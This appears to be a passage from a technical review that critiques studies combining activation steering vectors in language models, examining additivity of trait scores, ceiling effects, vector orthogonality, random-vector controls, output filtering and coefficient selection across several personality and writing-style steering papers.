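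For the Inventive and Nervous scores, additivity only requires that neither vector affects the other's trait. Neither vector changed the other's trait by more than 0.2 points on its own, and this stayed nearly true when they were combined. This result is useful and doesn't depend on the scale, because an unchanged score is unchanged on any scale. Only the Careless score tests whether two contributions to the same trait add up. The vectors raised it by 0.7 and 7.7 points separately and by 8.4 together, which is an exact match, although both contributions are small.

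### A score of 96 from a default of 91

Feng and colleagues also tested the Outgoing and Compassionate vectors as a pair, keeping the Outgoing coefficient at 1 and varying the Compassionate one. With both at 1, agreeableness reached 96.2 out of 100 and extraversion 85.6, which looks like a successful combination of the two traits. The table compares the agreeableness scores for the pair with those the paper reports separately for the Compassionate vector alone.

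| Compassionate coefficient | Agreeableness without Outgoing | Agreeableness with Outgoing | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 | +13.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 | +1.1 |

The agreeableness score is 91.0 without the Compassionate vector and 90.8 without any vector. If the Outgoing vector had completely cancelled the Compassionate one, the pair would still have scored about 91, because chat models are already agreeable. Similarly, the analogy baseline that returns the word closest to b gets most plurals right because "bananas" is already close to "banana". In both cases, a result that doesn't depend on the vector arithmetic can be mistaken for evidence that the arithmetic works.

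The Compassionate vector has an effect of about 5 points, with or without the Outgoing vector. The trait starts at 91, though, so there is little room to see how the two vectors combine. Extraversion would be a better test, since it starts at 45.4 and the Outgoing vector raises it to 85.0. But Feng and colleagues don't report extraversion with the Compassionate vector alone, so the interaction term for that score is unknown.

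Reversing the Compassionate vector moves agreeableness scores away from the top of the scale, and the two vectors' effects then no longer add. The reversed vector lowers agreeableness by 19.0 points alone but by only 5.7 with the Outgoing vector, which is 70% less. Feng and colleagues present the second figure as evidence that the vectors are independent. They compare only scores that include the Outgoing vector, where the changes of −5.7 in one direction and +5.2 in the other look linear. The comparison with the single vector assumes that both tests used the same questions, and the close agreement at coefficients of 0 and 1 supports this assumption.

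The Outgoing vector probably makes replies friendlier too. Adding it barely changes agreeableness when the score starts at 90.8, raising it only to 91.0, but when the reversed vector has lowered the score to 71.8, adding Outgoing raises it to 85.3. The interaction remains after converting the scores to log-odds, with the reversed vector still losing 59% of its effect when Outgoing is added. Subtraction also matters in practice. In one of the paper's examples, a public defender has to turn down a lunch invitation because of a deadline, and the steering adds Dependable while subtracting Outgoing and half of Compassionate.

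Models often score high on a trait without steering. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested vectors for 53 traits in two models. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. They found that 24 of the 53 traits were natural in Qwen3-8B, and 29 of the 52 they could test were natural in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both. If a researcher picked two of the 53 traits at random, the unsteered Qwen model would score at least 70 on both about one time in five. Those pairs would also pass the lower threshold of 50 that Zeng and colleagues use in their test of 171 trait pairs.

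Checking for this takes little compute. Scores from the unsteered model alone predicted how Zeng and colleagues classified 49 of the 53 Qwen traits after the full set of steering tests, which needs about thirty times as many answers.

Another option is to steer each dimension both ways and add the two scores. Feng and colleagues do this on the existing PersonalityBench test, which rates each end of a dimension from 1 to 5. Their vectors reached an average total of 9.60 out of 10 in Llama 3 8B. A model that ignored steering would score high at one end and low at the other, for a total of about 6 if the judge treats the ends as opposites. The 9.60 is therefore good evidence that the vectors work, but the test applied only one vector at a time.

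PERSONA's largest test of sums uses 800 conversation turns. The model first predicts which traits suit the situation, and a weighted sum of up to five vectors then steers its reply. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on which model was steered. This test compares the sum only with no steering, so a single well-chosen vector might have done as well. The judge's instructions, as printed in the paper, also label the two replies "Steered" and "Non-steered", which could influence its choice. The labels can't have decided every comparison, because the steered replies won only 48% to 61% of comparisons on depth of information.

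### Adding a vector to itself

The simplest sum of two steering vectors is v + v, or one vector with a coefficient of 2. The two copies cannot represent conflicting traits, so if effects add, the second should raise the score as much as the first. The table shows this test for five of PERSONA's vectors. For the last column, each score is divided by 100 and converted to log-odds as if it were a probability.

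| Trait | Unsteered | One copy | Two copies | Interaction, points | Interaction, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | −68.6 | −3.6 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | −26.9 | +0.1 |
| Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 | −17.4 | −0.3 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | +18.6 | +1.9 |

The first copy of the Careless vector adds 81 points and the second adds 12. For the Nervous vector, the second copy adds more than the first, 51 points compared with 33. The upper limit of the scale explains the result for Outgoing, where the interaction nearly disappears in log-odds. It doesn't explain the results for Careless and Nervous, because their two copies still add unequal amounts in log-odds: 5.2 and then 1.6 for Careless, and 1.7 and then 3.6 for Nervous.

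No other scale can fix both either. Suppose some increasing function g made both vectors additive. Then g would have to rise by the same amount from 2.8 to 83.8 as from 83.8 to 96.2, and by the same amount from 13.0 to 45.6 as from 45.6 to 96.8. But the range from 45.6 to 96.8 contains the range from 83.8 to 96.2, and the range from 2.8 to 83.8 contains the range from 13.0 to 45.6. So

g(96.8) − g(45.6) > g(96.2) − g(83.8) = g(83.8) − g(2.8) > g(45.6) − g(13.0),

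which contradicts the requirement that the first and last differences be equal.

A separate scale for each trait would make the scores additive, because some increasing function can always space three rising scores evenly. But that also means a researcher who picks the scale after seeing the scores can make any trait that keeps rising pass this test. Passing is evidence of additivity only if the researcher fixes the scale beforehand.

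Feng and colleagues report a linear relation between coefficient and score, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. They used an adapted personality questionnaire, so their scores may behave differently from the ones above. But a correlation of that size is weak evidence of linearity. The Careless scores for coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 0.7, 2.8, 83.8 and 96.2. Most of the rise comes between 0 and 1, yet the correlation between score and coefficient is still 0.93.

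Self-addition also helps in interpreting pairs of different vectors. Adding two slightly different Careless vectors would give an interaction term of around −69 points, which looks like severe interference but would mostly reflect that one vector alone produces nearly the full effect. With the Nervous vector, the same experiment would make the two vectors appear to strengthen each other. The more two vectors overlap, the more their sum behaves like a larger dose of one, so researchers need each vector's dose-response curve before they can attribute an interaction to the traits.

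### How close to perpendicular the vectors are

Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as "approximately orthogonal", that is, nearly perpendicular, and link this property to their success in adding them. Their own cosine similarities include these four:

- Calm and Dependable: 0.751
- Outgoing and Careless: 0.635
- Nervous and Careless: 0.601
- Calm and Careless: −0.714

A cosine of 0.751 is an angle of 41 degrees. Activations in this model have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The description doesn't fit these pairs, though it may fit others, such as Inventive and Nervous.

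Feng and colleagues attribute the large cosines to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. They argue that the overlap does little harm, because two copies of the Nervous vector raise the Nervous score by 83.8 points but the Careless score by only 15.4. Their point about behaviour is fair, but the same result shows that the cosine predicts behaviour poorly. If the two vectors are equally long, two copies of the Nervous vector move the activation 1.2 units along the Careless direction, further than the Careless vector does with a coefficient of 1. Yet the Careless vector produces a Careless score of 83.8, while the two Nervous vectors produce only 18.2.

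Side effects can be large even when the vectors are exactly perpendicular. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim steered Llama 3 8B towards and away from each Big Five trait and compared the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The openness vector changed openness by 3.1 points, but it changed neuroticism by 3.5 points in the opposite direction. After they made all five vectors perpendicular, the changes were still 2.9 and 3.0 points. Their earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), also reports clear correlations between trait directions. But Frising and Balcells found nearly perpendicular trait directions in a larger Llama model, so the angles seem to depend on the model or on how researchers extract the vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites a 2026 study by Kang and colleagues in which adding vectors worked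 when they were approximately perpendicular.

Default behaviour may explain part of the disagreement about side effects. Chat models are already agreeable and calm, so a side effect that makes them more so is hard to detect by comparing them with the unsteered model. Bhandari and colleagues compare positive steering with negative steering, which can reveal such effects. A result in PERSONA fits this explanation. The Outgoing vector's effect on agreeableness was 0.2 points when measured from the default, but 13.5 points after the reversed Compassionate vector had lowered the score.

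### Controls for combined vectors

Each weakness of the analogy test has a simple comparison that would expose it, and most of these comparisons have a counterpart in steering. The first three rows below start from Linzen's baselines. The norm of a vector is its length.

| Word analogies | Combined steering | What it checks | Reported in PERSONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word closest to b | No steering | Whether the model already shows the trait | Yes |
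| Word closest to b + a* | Each vector alone, scored on every trait | Whether one vector does all the work | For some traits |
| Offset subtracted instead of added | Reversed sign | Whether the direction matters | For single vectors and one pair |
| Offsets between random words | Random vectors of equal norm | Whether any change of that size has the effect | No |
| Offsets of shuffled pairs | Vectors from shuffled labels | Whether the recipe has the effect without the trait | No |
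| None, since cosine similarity ignores the length of the sum | Sums matched in total norm | Whether the effect comes from a larger total push | No |

Subtracting a vector is an especially useful test for traits with high default scores. Adding PERSONA's Dependable and Calm vectors raises the scores for those traits by less than a point, which could mean that the vectors do nothing. But subtracting them lowers the scores by 25 and 41 points, so the vectors do work, and adding them had little effect because the scores were already near the maximum.

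Random vectors sometimes do as well as the chosen one. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In several tests, the chosen steering vector changed accuracy no more clearly than 20 random vectors of the same length. Deng ran a similar control for combined vectors, counting how often steering made words associated with a trait more likely. The real vectors made them more likely in about 77% of cases, and the random ones in about 48%. But in individual tests the random vectors ranged from 10% to 76%, so one random vector is not enough for a comparison.

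When testing a pair of vectors, it also helps to replace only one with a random vector of the same length. Suppose a cheerful vector weakens the effect of a polite one. If the random vector weakens it just as much, the cause is probably the size of the added vector, not a conflict between cheerfulness and politeness.

Single vectors can pass these tests. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on seven behaviours, and the real vectors changed behaviour substantially more than random vectors of equal norm or vectors from shuffled labels did. But in *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that both kinds of control have limits. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the real one, so beating them is little evidence that a somewhat different direction would work less well. Vectors from shuffled labels can be too similar to the real one. When Luo and colleagues randomly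 reversed about half of the differences used to compute a vector against sycophancy, a quarter of the shuffled vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one.

This happens because random reversals rarely cancel exactly. With 128 pairs, one sign typically outnumbers the other by about 11, so a little of what the differences have in common remains. The parts they don't have in common shrink by a similar factor, so the shared direction can be prominent again once the vector is scaled back up. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because both parts shrink together. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines alongside the result. In a later experiment, they reversed exactly half of the differences in each block of 16, which should cancel most of the shared part.

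They also point out that vectors of equal length can differ in strength, because a model can be much more sensitive to one direction than to another. They therefore adjusted each coefficient until all vectors changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. A researcher could match sums of steering vectors in this way as well as by total norm. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, a fair comparison includes each vector alone at length 1 and at 1.41, the length of their sum.

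An even stricter control is a vector for a rival trait. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) builds two vectors from the same situations, using instructions that differ only in the ethical framework they name, then tests whether each vector raises its own framework's score more than the other vector does. This can reveal effects that come from being told to follow any framework, which a random vector would not reproduce.

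### Dropped outputs and best coefficients

Strong steering can make a model repeat itself or write nonsense, and some studies remove such text before scoring. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), for example, drops answers that are shorter than five tokens, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row, or have extremely low probability under the unsteered model.

Like input exclusion, removing failed outputs stops the most common failure from counting against the method. It can also make a useless second vector look helpful. Suppose a polite vector produces 100 coherent replies with an average politeness of 6 out of 10. Replies to the half of the prompts that are easy to steer average 8, and the rest average 4. Adding a second vector turns all the replies to the difficult prompts into nonsense and leaves the others unchanged. After the nonsense is removed, the average is 8, so the second vector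 seems to have made the model more polite even though none of the remaining replies changed.

Comparing the same prompts in every condition would reveal this, as would reporting how many replies remain. Scoring nonsense as zero is less reliable, because nonsense then looks like success when the aim is to reduce a trait such as sycophancy. A better measure is the share of replies that are coherent and show the trait at the intended level. Refusals need the same care, since PERSONA's judge can label a reply "REFUSAL" instead of scoring it, and the paper doesn't report how many replies received that label.

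Filtering vectors instead of replies can have a similar effect. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split a steering vector into many component directions and kept those that judge models rated as relevant, distinct and effective. They kept a vector only if its effect on the text matched its description well enough, so a good average score among the kept vectors partly reflects that selection. Hiramatsu and colleagues regard filtering as part of the method, which is reasonable if the goal is to find a few usable vectors. Excluding inputs can be defended in the same way, but in both cases the score is weaker evidence about the vectors that were not selected.

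Reporting only the best coefficient is another form of selection, and it favours combinations. A researcher who tries nine coefficients per vector tests 9 settings for a single vector but 81 for a pair. Suppose all the settings actually perform equally well, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 9 settings would then look about 3 points better than it is, and the best of 81 about 5 points better, so the pair would seem to beat the single vector.

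Raj avoids this by choosing the coefficient on one set of questions and measuring its effect on another. The effects on behaviour were strongly correlated between the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The side effects were harder to predict. Raj had chosen settings expected to lower scores by no more than one percentage point on any of three knowledge and reasoning tests, but only 37.5% of them stayed within that limit on new questions while still changing the behaviour. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead adjusts the coefficient until coherence is 80 out of 100, then compares trait scores at that level. This compares methods fairly but doesn't measure additivity, because the vectors may end up with different coefficients alone and together.

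Input exclusion bans a question's three input words regardless of the output and still scores the question, whereas a coherence filter removes the whole question if the output fails, so two methods can end up with scores for different questions. A filter can reflect real use better, though, because a deployed system can detect a garbled reply and generate another. The score then describes the system with its filter, and the result should account for the extra attempts. Both rules can also remove successes. When the example pairs "snow" with "white", input exclusion bans "white" as the colour of sugar. Similarly, a filter that rejects improbable text may reject a reply for having the unusual style that the researcher wanted steering to produce.

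## What happened when traits and styles were combined

The nearly additive result in *PERSONA* comes from one pair of vectors. Zeng and colleagues tested every pair of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, and nearly two thirds of the pairs lost a large part of at least one trait. Other studies that combined several vectors also report losses, but the causes differ, and in some cases part of the loss is due to the scoring.

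### All 171 pairs of 19 traits

The 19 traits include the Big Five, styles such as humorous, sarcastic and loquacious, and faults such as evil and sycophantic. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at a time at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest they used. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, rated both traits from 0 to 100. They then compared each trait's score in the pair with its score when steered alone, and sorted the pairs into three categories:

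- constructive: both traits score at least 50, and neither is more than 20 points below its score alone
- dominant: one trait scores at least 50, and the other is more than 20 points below its score alone
- destructive: both traits are more than 20 points below their scores alone

They counted 64 constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive pairs.

These definitions overlap. If one trait falls from 95 to 60 and the other from 90 to 40, the pair is both dominant and destructive. They also leave gaps, since a pair fits no category if one trait falls from 60 to 45 and the other keeps its score. The three counts add up to 171, so either no such pair occurred or Zeng and colleagues applied another rule that they did not report.

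The results differ between pairs that contain a default trait, meaning one that the unsteered model already shows strongly, and pairs that don't. Three of the 19 traits are defaults in this model. The combined score in the table is the sum of the two traits' scores, out of 200.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two default traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
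| One default trait | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| No default trait | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

Without default traits, only 29% of pairs are constructive, compared with 37% of all pairs.

The averages also suggest that Zeng and colleagues may not have applied their definitions strictly. A constructive pair needs a combined score of at least 100, and the 64 constructive pairs average only 106.1, or 6,791 points in total. The three pairs of defaults account for 515 points, and the 35 pairs without a default must account for at least 3,500. That leaves at most 2,776 for the 26 pairs with one default, an average of at most 107. To reach the averages in the table, the 22 dominant pairs with one default would then have to average at least 133. The dominant pairs, which lost much of one trait, would thus score higher than the constructive pairs, which kept both. This is possible but odd. A simpler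 explanation is that some pairs labelled constructive scored below 50 on one trait, so the counts are better treated as approximate.

### Anchors or high starting scores

No pair that included a default trait was destructive. Zeng and colleagues conclude that default traits act as anchors, meaning that at worst, only the other trait is suppressed. They infer that destructive interference occurs where a model is easiest to manipulate and is not a general property of adding vectors.

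The definitions alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a default trait scores 75 without steering and 83 with its own vector. If a second vector completely cancelled the first one's effect, the score would fall only 8 points, back to 75, and the trait would still count as preserved. A default trait can count as suppressed only if the second vector pushes it well below its unsteered level. But a trait that steering raises from 20 to 80 would count as suppressed after losing little more than a third of that increase.

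The counts also provide little evidence that a default trait protects the trait paired with it. In a dominant pair one trait loses more than 20 points, and in a destructive pair both do. Among the 120 pairs without a default, 125 of the 240 trait scores (52%) therefore fell by more than 20 points, compared with 22 of the 48 non-default trait scores (46%) in the mixed pairs. With only three default traits, a gap of six percentage points means little.

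Default traits may still be robust. If a model stays agreeable while a strong vector pushes it towards anger, a high starting score alone doesn't explain it. Testing this would require scoring agreeableness with only the anger vector applied. Zeng and colleagues report each single vector's effect only on its own trait, so readers can't check this or calculate an interaction term.

The pairs also had a larger total steering coefficient than the single vectors, since each pair's two coefficients of 2.5 summed to 5. If the two vectors are equally long, the average cosines that Zeng and colleagues report give the following lengths for the combined vector.

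| Category | Average cosine | Length of the sum, relative to one vector |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 0.13 | 1.50 |
| Dominant | −0.02 | 1.40 |
| Destructive | 0.24 | 1.57 |

Destructive pairs have the highest average cosine, although vectors that point in similar directions should strengthen each other. Angry and evil, for example, form a destructive pair but hardly seem to conflict. Adding two such vectors may have the same effect as giving one vector too large a coefficient, which garbles the text and lowers both scores. Doubling the coefficient of the angry vector alone would test this, but the highest setting used was 2.5. The paper also gives no coherence scores for the pairs. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors of equal length, so their results can't show how many of the 107 failures any second vector would have caused.

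The 171 pairs are not independent tests, because each trait appears in 18 of them. Angry, impolite and sarcastic appear in many of the destructive pairs, so a few vectors that are too strong at 2.5 could account for a large share of the failures.

### Two writing styles at once

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as emojis, archaic language and rhyme, and used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector, they searched for the layer and coefficient that gave the strongest style while keeping average coherence at least 75 out of 100.

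Some vectors hardly worked even alone. In both models, the most effective included bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal tone, which affect a whole text. Rhyme, screenplay format and tweet style were among the least effective. Combining vectors can't be expected to make weak ones work, so the drops below are relative to each vector's score when used alone.

Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of combining two vectors:

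- Orthogonalised: remove from one vector the part that points along the other, then add both with their tuned coefficients.
- Different layers: add each vector at its own layer with its tuned coefficient.
- Tuned mean: multiply each vector by its tuned coefficient, then average the results.
- Unit norm: scale the vectors to length 1, average them, and multiply by a coefficient that is the same for all pairs.

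The test questions were the same kind as those used to build the vectors, so a change of task does not explain the drops.

| Model and method | Average style score | Change from single vectors | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, orthogonalised | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
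| Qwen, unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, orthogonalised | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama, different layers | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama, tuned mean | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama, unit norm, layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama, unit norm, layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost about 16 to 40 points, and the methods that kept more of the style usually produced less coherent text. Unit norm at layer 20 was the only method with a moderate loss and acceptable coherence in both models, but it produced one style more strongly than the other, with averages of 63.0 and 49.7 in Qwen.

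The first three methods partly overlap. When two vectors have different tuned layers, the orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods can't combine them at one layer, so Subbiah and colleagues used the different-layers method instead. The three methods' results therefore differ only for pairs whose vectors share a tuned layer.

### How much of the loss is dilution

The orthogonalised and different-layers methods do not divide the vectors by the number of traits, so dilution can't explain their losses of 16 to 29 points. Their coherence scores are also low, between 37 and 56. Subbiah and colleagues had already made each vector about as strong as coherent text allowed, so adding a second of similar strength was likely to make the text less coherent. The losses may therefore come from the vectors' combined strength rather than from conflict between the styles.

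By contrast, unit norm at layer 16 produces almost perfectly coherent text, but the styles are weak, as dilution would predict. The shared coefficient is twice the average length of the vectors at that layer. Averaging two vectors halves each one, so each is added at about the average length, like a typical vector with a coefficient of 1. A style that needs a coefficient of 2 when steered alone gets only half of that in the pair.

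Subbiah and colleagues do not report how each vector scores alone at the strength it has in the pair, so the size of the dilution is unknown. For example, if a style scored 76 alone at its tuned strength, 40 alone at half strength, and 36 in the pair, dilution would account for 36 of the 40 points lost and the second vector for the other 4.

They also combined up to four vectors for tasks from PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes summaries and emails to match a user's preferences. The preferences come in sets of four meant to complement each other, such as formal tone, alliteration, strong emotion and second-person narration. GPT-4o rated how well each text matched the preferences on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating fell for every method as they added vectors, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below.

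Under unit norm, each of four vectors has half the strength it has in a pair. The total push also shrinks (the average of four perpendicular vectors is 29% shorter than the average of two), which may be why coherence rose as the number of vectors increased. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the coefficient with each added trait. The orthogonalised and different-layers methods don't dilute the vectors in this way, but they also declined, and their text became incoherent. Dilution is therefore a likely cause of the decline in the unit-norm methods, and overload is a likely cause in the other two.

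A set of four vectors can score near zero partly because some of them would have failed on the task even if used alone. When Subbiah and colleagues moved from short questions to emails and summaries, several individual vectors lost much of their effect. Header structure and second-person narration transferred badly in both models, while the tweet style became stronger.

### Retuning the strength for each combination

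In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) also averaged vectors, but for each combination they searched for the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent. They used six conversational tones from the ToneBank dataset and ten debating styles from DebateMix. A classifier then estimated the probability of each tone or style from the last layer's activations.

The table shows how much steering raised the probability of the target tones or styles, averaged over all combinations, and the highest increase the measure allows.

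| Dataset and model | One vector | Two vectors | Three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo 2 7B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| ToneBank, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| ToneBank, Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ToneBank, highest possible | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DebateMix, OLMo 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| DebateMix, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| DebateMix, highest possible | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

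The limits follow from the classifier's softmax output, which forces the probabilities of all tones to sum to 1. Even if a text combines its target tones perfectly, their probabilities can average at most 0.5 for two tones and 0.33 for three. Without steering, the six tones average 1/6, or about 0.17, so the largest possible increase for two tones is 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33. This assumes that Oozeer and colleagues averaged over the target tones, as their description suggests.

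Mistral's increase drops from 0.24 with one vector to 0.12 with two, but the largest possible increase falls even faster. In all five rows of results, two vectors produce a larger share of the possible increase than one does, so the drop from one vector to two is not evidence that the vectors interfere. The drop from two to three is better evidence, because in four of the five rows it is steeper than the fall in the possible increase.

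Oozeer and colleagues retuned the coefficient each time, so division by a fixed number can't explain this drop. But retuning does not remove the limit on the total shift. If text stays coherent only up to a shift of length R, then n perpendicular vectors of equal length can each have a length of at most R/√n. With three vectors, each can have at most about 58% of the strength it could have alone. Whether this is enough to explain the drop depends on how each tone responds to its coefficient.

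### Five behaviours and eight sums

Doubts about adding steering vectors go back to van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), who combined five vectors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. The vectors were for agreeableness, opposition to immigration, short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and political sycophancy. They measured the share of the model's multiple-choice answers that matched the behaviour.

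Researchers merged the vectors at one layer in eight ways, taking their sum or mean, with or without tuned coefficients, and adding or subtracting the result. Only short-sightedness showed substantial effects in the intended direction, and not consistently. Subtracting the weighted sum, for example, made the model more short-sighted instead of less. For immigration, adding the merged vector generally reduced the behaviour and subtracting it increased it. Some combinations made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

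The four means divide each vector's strength by five, which probably weakens them too much. The unweighted sums apply some vectors at the wrong strength. When each vector was used alone at layer 15, the best coefficient was 0.5 for agreeableness and 2 for short-sightedness, so a coefficient of 1 gave agreeableness twice its best strength and short-sightedness half. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect even alone, but it still added to the total steering, so it acted more like an unwanted extra vector than a fifth trait.

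van der Weij and colleagues had more success when they added each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking then responded about as well as they had to single vectors. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable, and small coefficients moved agreeableness the wrong way. The model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points at coefficients of −1 and 1.

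This is weaker evidence for using separate layers than it seems. They tried 81 overall strengths for that method but only one for each merged vector, so a merged vector might also have worked at a better strength. Hoppe and colleagues, by contrast, report that independently trained vectors at successive layers make the text less coherent and less faithful to the intended traits.

### Answers that are short and in another language

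Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One vector changed the language of the answer from English to one of nine others, another made answers shorter, and a third made the model less likely to refuse. The researchers also added vectors at separate layers, with the language vector at an early layer and the other two at a middle layer.

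Each combination's score was the harmonic mean of its separate scores, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, scores of 0.9 for language success, 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for conciseness have a harmonic mean of 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70.

Steering for both language and fewer refusals scored higher on average than written instructions in all four models. Steering for both language and conciseness generally scored lower than instructions, and its results varied more between languages. Kang and colleagues link this difference to how much the vectors overlap. The language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly at later layers, while the language and refusal vectors are nearly perpendicular.

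However, models readily follow a request for a short answer in German, while safety training makes them less likely to follow a request not to refuse. Steering can therefore beat instructions more easily with the refusal pair, whatever the angle between the vectors. Kang and colleagues also measured conciseness in tokens, and some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. If an English answer has 200 tokens, cutting it to 100 gives a conciseness score of 0.5. The same short answer in a language that needs 60% more tokens has 160 and scores only 0.2. They mention this sensitivity to token counts as a possible reason for the variation.

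The models again scored higher with all three vectors than with instructions, but the results varied more between languages than they did with two vectors. These instructions also included the refusal request, so this comparison has the same weakness.

### Whether angles predict which pairs fail

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may have to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. Their results for individual languages partly support this. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the refusal vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the languages whose vectors overlapped most with it. But they measured this overlap, using cosine similarity, at late layers and added the vectors at layers 12 and 28, so it is not clear why the overlap should matter.

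In larger comparisons, the cosine between two directions only weakly predicts how one trait's vector affects another trait. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that in several tests on Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the cosine explained almost none of the variation in these effects in new data. Adjusting the cosine for how activations normally vary raised the share explained to 16–23%. In one set of results, significant side effects occurred at every level of similarity.

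*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors for five traits of AI agents, including autonomy, persistence and deference, had overlapping effects on behaviour, even though no two vectors had a cosine above 0.086. The traits seem to share a general tendency to act independently, which vectors in several different directions can affect.

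*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) considers the activation h + v₁ + λv₂ and proves, under its assumptions, that a large enough λ gives both traits if the overlap of their directions is zero or positive, but that no value of λ does if the overlap is negative. The negative case depends on fixing the first coefficient at 1. At a cosine of −0.5, two vectors of equal length halve each other's shifts, and doubling both coefficients restores them. Traits with negative overlap can therefore still be combined, as long as the model tolerates the larger coefficients.

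Overlap also appears in a method that changes the model's weights instead of its activations. *Personality Vector* (2025) merged weight changes for all five Big Five dimensions into one model, and control over the individual traits became weaker. The paper links this to overlap between the vectors, which had cosines above 0.3. Randomly removing part of each vector before merging improved control. This does not prove that overlap was the cause, because the removal reduces some of the overlap but also changes the vectors in other ways.

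### A vector for both traits at once

Another test of addition is to build a vector from examples that show two traits together and compare it with the sum of the two separate vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* did this for pairs of eight personality tendencies from Carl Jung's theory, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. For each pair, the researchers added the two tendencies' scores for each of more than 2,100 fictional characters. They then built the combined vector by subtracting the average activation for the ten lowest-scoring characters from the average for the ten highest.

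They scaled this joint vector to length 1 and found the weighted sum of the two separate vectors closest to it. The residual, r, is the length of the difference between the joint vector and this sum, and the cosine between them is √(1 − r²).

| Model | Residual, matching traits | Cosine | Residual, unrelated traits | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
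| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The paper describes the remaining parts as substantial in Llama and Qwen. Still, a cosine of 0.92 means the best sum points in nearly the same direction as the joint vector, and with only ten characters on each side, some of the difference may be noise. The results for unrelated traits also show that much of the match is not specific to the combination, especially in Gemma.

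The best weighted sum of two vectors often differs from the plain sum. For introverted thinking with extroverted intuition in Llama, the best weights were 0.93 and 0.25. Simply adding the two vectors would give intuition much more weight. The joint vector for this combination changed both questionnaire scores, but the researchers did not compare it with either sum, so it is unclear whether adding the separate vectors would work as well.

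### Why some sums look additive and others fail

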